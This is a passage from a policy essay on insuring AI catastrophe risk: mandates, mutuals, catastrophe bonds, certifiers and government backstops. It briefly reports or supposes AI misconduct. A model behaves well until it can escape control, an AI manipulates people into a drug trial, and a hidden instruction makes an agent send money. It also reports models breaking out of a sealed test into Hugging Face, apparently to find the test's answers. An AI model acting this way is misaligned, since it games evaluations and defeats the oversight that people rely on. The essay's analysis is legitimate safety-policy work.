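Trout argues that this race leads developers to neglect research on rare disasters, and points to reports of rushed safety evaluations and to OpenAI closing a team that worked on controlling future, more powerful AI. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% wanted safety research prioritized more. The same share said so when the question also mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions, but fewer said "much more". Trout infers that the experts worry most about neglected catastrophes. The survey is weak evidence, since researchers in most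 fields would like their subject to get more attention and the wording changed in only one respect.

An insurer doesn't care which developer gets ahead. If it covered all of them and made the month of tests a condition of cover, no developer would lose customers to another by testing. Premium discounts wouldn't be enough, because an insurer with a $300 million limit can justify a discount of only $1.5 million for the tests, far less than the $400 million of lost profit. The insurer would have to refuse cover to developers that didn't test, which would work only if they needed the cover.

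### Research that rivals can copy

Some precautions protect only one company's product, but a safety discovery can help every developer. Suppose five developers could each gain $60 million from safety research that costs $100 million. The research is worth $300 million to them together, but none will pay for it alone, because the other four could copy the results.

The law professor Weil (2024) thinks liability should be at the centre of AI policy, but in *The limits of liability* he argues against relying too heavily on lawsuits. Making each developer pay for its own accidents doesn't reward it for the benefits its research brings to others. Weil suggests using prizes and public subsidies for that.

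An insurer that covered most developers could pay for some of this research, for the same reason that car insurers pay for crash tests. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, AIUC co-founder Dattani (2026) wants developers to pool their safety research through an insurer they own together. Trout expects an insurer to be most interested in tests for dangerous abilities and in ways of controlling AI agents that aren't fully trusted. It would have little reason to fund an entirely new way of building AI, because that wouldn't make its clients' existing products safer.

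### Optimism and bailouts

The earlier calculations assume that developers know the odds. If a developer with $20 billion to lose puts the chance of the $50 billion accident at 0.1% instead of 1%, it will value halving that chance at $10 million instead of $100 million. It will then refuse the $35 million precaution, sincerely believing that it's being responsible.

Trout thinks such optimism is likely in AI because start-up founders tend to be more confident than other people and investors reward them for taking big risks. Competition also favors optimists, since the first company to release a dangerous model is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

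Even well-intentioned developers can release a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten developers, it's about 40%.

A manager may also leave before an accident happens. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, a manager who stays for four years has a 96% chance of leaving before one happens, but has to explain the safety budget every quarter. Insurance can help because a premium turns a possible future loss into a bill the manager has to pay now. An insurer may also estimate the risk more soberly than an ambitious founder. But it has no record of AI disasters either, and its premium reflects only the part of the loss it covers.

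A developer might also expect the government to rescue it. If it thinks there is an even chance that taxpayers would cover its losses, a precaution that would otherwise be worth $100 million to it is worth only $50 million. Trout says a rescue requires a disaster big enough to force the government to act and an industry the government thinks it can't do without, which is how American politicians increasingly describe AI.

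It's hard to know how strong this effect is. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the government helped with the emergency but seems to have given the companies responsible little lasting help. A disaster could also turn the public against AI, and a government restricting developers would be less likely to rescue them. Insurance wouldn't change the effect much, since the largest policies are small compared with a loss that might prompt a bailout.

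### Harms no court can compensate

All of this assumes that somebody can sue. If AI caused human extinction, there would be no claimants, courts or insurers. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that a smaller catastrophe could also stop the legal system from working.

The gap between private and social value then becomes enormous. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the precaution is worth $80 billion a year, without counting future generations. It is worth $965,000 to the owners of a $965 billion company. It is worth at most $300 to an insurer with a $300 million limit, and nothing if nobody would survive to make a claim. The people who run these companies also have a strong personal reason to prevent extinction, because they would die too, but insurance premiums don't reflect that reason.

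Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, but hopes that preventing smaller disasters would make it less likely. This is plausible for some precautions. Better security against models copying themselves to outside computers, for example, would help against both theft and a permanent loss of control. Trout's hope is less plausible for a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop anyone from interfering.

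Courts also struggle with harms that are spread out or indirect. Weil's examples are AI misinformation in an election, which probably gives no voter a legal claim, and a developer that publishes its methods and so pushes its rivals to hurry. Liability is harder to establish across borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives patients bad advice, they may be able to sue the local company, but the law is unsettled on whether they can hold the American developer responsible. If they can't, the developer's insurer doesn't have to pay for the harm.

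Weil proposes to address uninsurable disasters by charging developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer would pay compensation for their injuries and punitive damages for the risk that a similar system could have done something far worse.

If there are *n* near misses for every catastrophe, a court can recover the full expected harm by charging the developer 1/*n* of the catastrophe's harm for each near miss. A developer that can pay at most $20 billion each time could then cover the full harm of a $200 billion catastrophe if there were 10 near misses for each one, or a $20 trillion catastrophe if there were 1,000. But courts would have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, which nobody yet knows how to do well. Some American states, including California and New York, also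 don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so the pressure there would fall on developers, not their insurers.

Weil concedes that the approach fails if catastrophes come without warning. A system that understood its situation might behave well in every drug trial until it had a chance to escape human control, so the developer would never have paid for a near miss beforehand.

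## Insurance mandates, industry mutuals and government backstops

Left to themselves, insurers exclude the rare AI disasters that they could do most to prevent. Governments have dealt with similar problems in other industries by making companies buy insurance, encouraging them to set up a mutual insurer, and promising to pay losses too big for private insurers. Most proposals for AI borrow from American nuclear power, which has all three.

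### Insuring a reactor

In the 1950s private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power stations at any price the utilities could pay, according to CSIS. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 got round this by splitting the cost of an accident into layers. Trout and colleagues give rough figures for the current version:

1. The operator's own liability policy pays the first $500 million.
2. The country's reactor operators together pay the next $13 billion, including those that had nothing to do with the accident.
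3. The federal government stands behind the rest.

The shared layer covers about 100 reactors. Operators pay at most $130 million per reactor, and only after an accident. The layer provides money that a single operator might not have, and gives each operator a reason to worry about safety at other plants. The Act protected victims and also increased adoption by making commercial nuclear power possible.

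The liability policies come from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool set up by insurance companies. Trout says ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium by an "Engineering Rating Factor" based on the findings. No rival can sell the same compulsory cover, so ANI doesn't risk losing a plant to a cheaper insurer after helping to make it safer. The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mainly covers damage to their own plants.

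Trout gives insurers some of the credit for a fall of more than 90% in critical safety incidents. That's hard to confirm, because a federal regulator also supervises the plants and the operators police each other. The evidence that the insurers understood the risk is stronger. In the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the estimate in the latest government report was once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that means one incident every four years rather than one every 200. The insurers turned out to be roughly right, although they had a reason to err on the high side, since a higher estimate justifies a higher premium.

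### Where the comparison with AI fails

CSIS wants a version of this system for AI but warns against copying it. American reactors stand at known sites under a single regulator, and an accident happens in one place, so it is easy to tell whether the government should pay. But businesses have built a few AI models into millions of processes, so one fault could cause losses at thousands of companies with no common regulator.

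This is a stronger objection to insuring deployers than to insuring developers. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and a law could name them. Deciding who should pay after an accident is harder. Nuclear law makes the operator alone liable, so everyone knows in advance whose policy will pay. After an AI accident, the developer, the software company that adapted the model and the business that used it could each blame the others.

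Reactors also change slowly. The insurers' 1970s estimate would have been much less useful if utilities had replaced their reactors with more powerful ones every few months.

### Two ways to require insurance

A law requiring AI insurance would deal with companies that don't buy enough because most of the payout would go to other people. Trout compares a version that would do little with one that might work:

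| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small accidents | Named catastrophes, such as infrastructure failures and biological attacks |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Barred for the named catastrophes |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
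| Insurer's credit rating | No minimum | High |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for business under the broad version. They would put modest effort into judging the risk, exclude catastrophes, and wait for claims data, much as cyber insurers did. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through their captive insurers. Businesses would at least know more clearly what their policies covered.

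The broad version might do more good than Trout allows, because it would help people harmed by small companies. The furniture shop in the earlier example saved $6,000 a year by going without insurance, but left other people with $3,000 of expected losses. Under a mandate, the shop would pay the $6,000 and its insurer would pay those losses. The shop would still gain from using its AI agent, though a business that gained less might stop using AI.

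The narrow version would cost ordinary deployers nothing directly. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a developer's catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6–10% of the limit per year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. This is very expensive compared with insurance for technology companies' professional mistakes, which usually costs 0.3–3% of the limit. A 10% premium would be enough to pay out the full limit once every ten years, and much of it presumably compensates insurers for not knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

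Trout expects no insurer to offer more than about $500 million of cover. A $2 billion mandate would require at least four times as much as the market would supply. At the same rate of 6–10%, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could easily afford that if an insurer would sell it the policy.

### An insurer owned by its customers

Trout would prefer that developers solve the shortage by forming a mutual. If they refused, the government could threaten to make insurers cover them together through a joint underwriting association, a pool much like ANI. Trout thinks the pool would also work, but with higher prices and less effort to prevent accidents.

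A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so they benefit when it reduces losses. Members can judge each other's work better than an outside insurer could, and can lend the mutual engineers. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals. Most shipowners insure their liabilities through mutuals, as do many of the largest American law firms, even though they compete fiercely (Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, 2025). In September 2026, Trout and AIUC's founders, Kvist and Dattani, called for a mutual of leading AI developers that would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. They point out that court cases usually end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation.

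A $2 billion limit would not close the gap in safety spending by itself. In the earlier example, a $35 million precaution halved a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion accident. The precaution was worth $250 million a year to society but would be worth only $10 million a year to an insurer with a $2 billion limit. But a mutual's owners also care about losses that never become claims, such as the customers they would all lose after a disaster. The mutual could also require every member to run the same tests, so that none would lose business by testing.

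The members might also use the mutual to go easy on each other or to keep out new competitors. The exemption that shields insurers from much of American antitrust law doesn't cover boycotts, so Trout says the mutual couldn't arbitrarily turn a developer away. As for leniency, Trout says that no member would control the board and that the insurer would need a high credit rating. Those rules would protect the mutual's finances, but they wouldn't stop all the members from agreeing on a weak standard.

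*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) supports shared residual liability, a more forceful way to make developers watch each other. If one developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, the others would have to pay the rest, much as nuclear reactor operators do.

If one of five developers that can each pay up to $20 billion causes the $50 billion accident, it would pay $20 billion and each of the others $7.5 billion. The precaution would then be worth $100 million a year to the developer taking the risk and $37.5 million to each of its four rivals. The total of $250 million equals its value to society. The rivals might form a mutual to protect themselves, and would have good reason to inspect each other thoroughly. But a careful company could owe billions for an accident it had no power to prevent, which might discourage new developers from entering the market. And if the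 harm exceeds the $100 billion that the five can pay between them, the precaution would still be worth less to them than to society.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds are another way to raise money that insurers won't provide. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose adapting the bonds that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a predefined AI disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it.

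Reti and Weil suppose that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Investors in catastrophe bonds want much more than their expected loss, especially when they don't understand the risk well, so Reti and Weil add four to six times that amount:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if governments made the bonds compulsory. Even $5 billion would cover only a tenth of the cost of the $50 billion accident.

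The bonds could also reward safety. An independent index would score each developer's precautions, and safer developers would pay investors less. For example, suppose investors in a developer's $100 million bond charge the expected yearly loss plus five times that amount. If better safety cut the expected loss from 2% to 1% of the bond, the developer's yearly payment would fall from $12 million to $6 million. The developer would save $6 million a year, while expected payouts would fall by $1 million.

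That only works if the index measures real safety. Investors would have money at stake, but they probably wouldn't inspect a developer themselves, so the scheme would depend almost entirely on who produced the index. A developer that persuaded the index's producer to give it a good score would get cheap cover and have less to lose from an accident.

The bond also needs a precise rule for when to pay. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but the payment might not match the harm. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when the event happens and paying it out after a court confirms liability.

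An AI disaster would probably lower the price of technology shares, so investors would lose on their bonds and their shares together. They might bet against technology companies to protect themselves. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk is higher than developers assume. It might also just mean that investors can't tell what the risk is.

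### Incident reports and clearer policies

The cheapest of CSIS's four recommendations is a national database of AI incidents. It would ease insurers' shortage of claims data, which makes cover expensive or unavailable for businesses that want to adopt AI.

CSIS bases its proposal for AI incident reporting on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, because NASA removes their names and reporting gives them some protection from punishment. AI companies would get similar protections for reporting ordinary incidents, while the law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

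Compulsory reporting matters most, because Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will ever volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations. Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act also requires reports, but mostly only regulators will see them, so they may do little to help insurers set prices.

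CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to publish than cyberattacks, since knowing that an AI invented a medical code doesn't help a criminal. That is true of simple errors, but a report of how a hidden instruction made an agent send money to a stranger would help a thief. The database would need to withhold some details until developers fixed the fault.

To reduce confusion over what insurance covers, CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London gave its insurers a similar order about cyberattacks in 2019. CSIS admits that the deadline would produce some new exclusions. The deadline might therefore slow AI adoption at first, as businesses discover that they have no cover, and help adoption later if enough of them buy cover.

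### Who picks the certifier?

CSIS also wants governments to license private companies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI systems. An insurer could then rely on their findings instead of on what a client chose to reveal. The non-profit Fathom developed the idea and funded CSIS's research. If the scheme worked, it would probably help adoption too. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors.

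Connecticut has gone furthest. A law signed in June 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department license up to five certifiers in a pilot that starts in July 2027. The state sets the outcomes, and the certifiers decide how to test for them. Companies don't have to take part, but a certificate will count in their favour if they are sued. The University of Connecticut will study the results and recommend whether to make the scheme permanent.

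An Ohio bill would go further and presume that a certified company isn't liable for the kinds of harm the certifier checked for. A victim could overcome the presumption only with strong evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the certifier. This would make claims harder to win and so weaken an insurer's interest in safety. The bill was still in committee in August.

Weil objects that in these schemes the developer chooses and pays its own certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling risky securities shopped around for the agency that would give those securities the most generous rating. A certifier that needs repeat business has the same reason to be lenient as those agencies did.

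CSIS replies that certifiers, unlike the rating agencies, would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio schemes bar certifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. But a certifier can still depend on fees from those companies. Weil adds that to spot bad certificates, a government would need most of the expertise that the scheme is supposed to supply.

Weil would make developers buy liability insurance instead and let the insurers do the checking. An insurer could hire the same experts, and would lose money if they were wrong. The government would only need to set minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay. Supporters of certifiers point to Underwriters Laboratories, a private company whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that the company earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who backed it in 1894 because they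 had to pay when buildings burned. Weil's model for AI is the crash-test institute that car insurers fund.

Weil is right that someone with money at stake should choose the certifier, but developers would choose their own insurer. Cyber insurers had plenty of money at stake and still relied on questionnaires, partly because they feared losing clients. A compulsory mutual or pool would solve this better than competing insurers, because developers could not switch to another insurer. For the most extreme risks, Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, since the harm would far exceed what it could pay. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight.

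### When the government pays

CSIS also recommends a government backstop for AI disasters too large for private insurers. Its main benefit would be to keep businesses running afterwards. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 11, 2001, building projects and flights stalled, partly because lenders required the cover. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown that insurers worsened by withdrawing cover. Their estimate is a guess about an extreme case, but the terrorism example shows how the damage could spread.

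CSIS prefers the layered nuclear scheme to the terrorism insurance programme Congress created in 2002, which it says has worked partly as a subsidy. Under a plan it takes from Trout and colleagues, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million of losses from an AI disaster, an industry fund would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would pay only above that. CSIS would wait for better loss data before putting the plan into effect, and would have Congress define in advance which disasters qualify.

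In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes similar layers but would have the industry's fund pay for smaller, recurring losses. That would help companies that can't find ordinary insurance. But if the fund charged every company the same, they would have much less reason to be careful, as seems to have happened with Michigan's fund for leaking fuel tanks.

CSIS says a backstop would cost nothing if no disaster ever triggered it, but the government's promise to pay could still change how developers behave. If the industry's fund held $20 billion, the government would owe $29.5 billion after the $50 billion accident. If that accident had a 1% chance of happening each year, the promise would be worth $295 million a year.

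The moral hazard this creates depends on who would otherwise have paid. A developer with only $20 billion to lose could never have paid the government's share, so the government's promise mostly helps victims. But a developer with $131 billion could have paid for everything, so limiting its liability weakens its incentive to take precautions. If the law capped the industry's bill at $20.5 billion, the precaution that halves the risk would be worth $102.5 million a year to the industry instead of $250 million. The government could preserve the incentive by paying victims quickly and then recovering the money from any developer that had it.

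The government could also charge developers for its backstop. Trout thinks a well-priced backstop could work like a pollution tax, making developers pay in advance for risks that no insurer would take. The price would have to rise with the risk. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from funds like the one for American oil spills, which gets most of its money from a per-barrel tax that stays the same however carefully a company handles its oil.

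### What governments have done so far

No American legislature seems to have taken up a bill in 2026 that would require AI companies to carry insurance. The closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July with bipartisan support. It would make the largest developers hire licensed certifiers, and Weil says adding an insurance requirement would take only an amendment. An earlier draft, described by CSIS, required a certifier within a year and new checks every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. California's main certification bill failed.

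Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's, and *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI.

China has focused on increasing the supply of insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, including AI as a priority. They propose a national reserve system to support specialised policies and name three pilot regions, including the areas around Beijing and Shanghai. PICC, a state-controlled insurer, already sells cover for generative AI that infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation. According to CSIS, technology insurance premiums grew about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for Chinese insurance overall.

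This addresses the shortage of insurance and should help adoption, but it isn't obviously good for safety. A private insurer can threaten to refuse careless clients, but a state insurer under orders to spread AI may find that threat hard to carry out. The national reserves would also reduce its losses from insuring careless companies. CSIS describes the measures as a way to speed up adoption and mentions no safety conditions.

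### Insurance without liability

An insurance mandate gives insurers little reason to prevent accidents if victims can't win in court. Halving a 1% yearly chance of an accident saves an insurer with a $2 billion policy an expected $10 million a year if it always has to pay. If victims win only one case in ten, the saving falls to $1 million, and the insurer would gain more by spending on legal defense than on prevention.

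Trout therefore wants developers to be liable for certain catastrophes even when nobody can prove negligence, and points to American factories as a precedent. From the 1910s, new laws made employers pay for workers' injuries regardless of fault, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery also helped, though Trout partly credits the laws for the better machinery.

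The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) contains a model bill that would make the most advanced AI developers automatically liable if their AI killed at least 100 people or did $1 billion of property damage. The bill would also void contracts that shift this liability to others. The institute's summary doesn't mention compulsory insurance, so a bankrupt developer might still leave victims unpaid.

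OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would instead protect developers from liability for disasters of about that size (PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). According to Eastland (2026), the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects a fight over who pays (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

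If developers had to buy insurance, their insurers would have a new reason to lobby for narrower liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of the legal reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. The study is the strongest of these replies, but it covers a different period and different industries. Developers also lobby for themselves, as the Illinois bill shows. A mutual would give them a shared organisation to lobby through, so it would be wise to settle the liability rules before creating one.

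### What a regulator can do

A related worry is that private rules will displace public ones. Legislators may feel that insurers are already handling the problem, and the government may never hire enough people who understand AI. CSIS adds that insurers aren't accountable to voters and don't have to consider harms beyond their own losses. It still thinks insurers are often the only ones who can keep up with a new technology, since Congress argued about cybersecurity for decades and passed only narrow laws.

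Trout thinks private and public rules can support each other. Insurers may push for stricter laws, as they did with airbags, and companies may take private rules more seriously if they expect the government to step in when those rules fail. Nuclear power supports this view, because ANI's inspections never replaced the federal regulator. But that regulator was already strong, and a government with few AI experts might well rely on insurers too much.

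Some tasks need public authority. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). State laws on the most advanced models, passed in California, New York and Illinois, focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has already used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

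Blocking a model matters most when the possible harm is far above any policy limit. Suppose a new model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a million deaths. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion. Three months of extra tests would halve that, saving society $500 million, but would cost the public $100 million in delayed benefits. A regulator should therefore order the delay. An insurer with a $2 billion policy limit would save only $100,000 in expected claims.

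An insurer's refusal to cover a model would stop its release only if the law required insurance. Even then, the refusal might reflect the insurer's lack of money or data more than the model's danger. Trout calls it a "pyrrhic victory" if AI development stops because nobody can buy insurance. Weil says the system is working if a company has to slow down because it can't afford its premium. That is reasonable when the premium tracks the risk. But at a premium of 6–10% of the coverage limit, much of the price may reflect insurers' ignorance, and a safe developer could have to stop along with a dangerous one.

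Regulators misjudge risks too. They may slow adoption more than they should, because they don't lose money on their mistakes and the public is more likely to blame them for an accident than for delaying a useful product. An insurer's estimate of the risk could help, since the insurer has staked money on it.

But insurers also have little reason to investigate accidents that cost them nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently looking for the test's answers. The models didn't touch any customer data. Weil points out that the same containment failures could lead to much worse accidents, so there was a lot to learn from this one. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done, but it had no contract with OpenAI and little power to insist. CSIS reported that OpenAI had not agreed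 by early September. A regulator with the right powers could have ordered OpenAI to hand it over.
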